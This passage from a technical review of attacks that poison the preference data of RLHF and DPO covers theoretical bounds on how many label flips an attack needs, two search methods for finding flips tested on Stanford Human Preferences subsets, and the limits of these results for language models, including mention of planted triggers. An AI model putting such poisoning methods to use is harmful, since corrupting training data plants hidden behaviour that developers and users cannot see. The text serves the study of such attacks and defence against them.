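where B is the largest change one flip can make and m is the largest cosine, ignoring sign, between the changes from two flips. With ‖g†‖ = 10 and B = 1, this rules out attacks with up to 99 flips if all the changes are at right angles, 27 if m is 0.1, and 9 if some of them are parallel. Similar comparisons are thus easier to exploit together.

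Yang and colleagues proposed two search methods, one based on lattice reduction for small datasets and a faster greedy one for small flip budgets. They tested both on subsets of the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, one with 50 comparisons and 7 flips (14 per cent) and one with 401 comparisons and 10 flips (2.5 per cent). On the smaller subset, both methods found all seven labels. The retrained policy was a distance of 0.224 from the clean policy and about 0.012 from the target. If the distance is an average over prompts, as in the policy-teaching paper, its maximum is 2, so the attack shifted about 11 per cent of the probability.

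The researchers constructed each target by choosing labels to flip and calculating the result, so a successful attack always existed. The experiments therefore show that the methods can recover a planted attack, but not how many flips an attacker would need to produce a harmful policy chosen in advance.

### Differences from language-model training

Like the offline lower bound, most of these theorems assume that rewards or policies depend in a simple way on fixed features, which a language model does not have. Yang and colleagues also give an exact formula for the effect of a flip on general policies, but that effect depends on the model's current parameters, so the attacker can no longer add up fixed vectors. Nika and colleagues say it is unclear whether their attacks are feasible beyond the linear setting. Their attacker must also write a response whose features differ from another's by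 a prescribed vector, which may be difficult with real text.

The exponential factor depends on whether a response is modeled as one step or many. DPO treats the whole response as one action, so H is 1 and only the range of reward differences matters. If each token counted as a step, a 500-token response would give a factor of e^500 in the multi-agent lemma, and the guarantee would be meaningless.

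None of the four papers tests its results on a large language model. Mandal and colleagues report preliminary simulations in a grid world and leave language models to future work, and the multi-agent paper has no experiments. Nika and colleagues cite other researchers who have poisoned the preference data of language models by flipping labels, adding comparisons and planting triggers. These experiments show that such attacks can work, but they don't test the budgets in the theorems.
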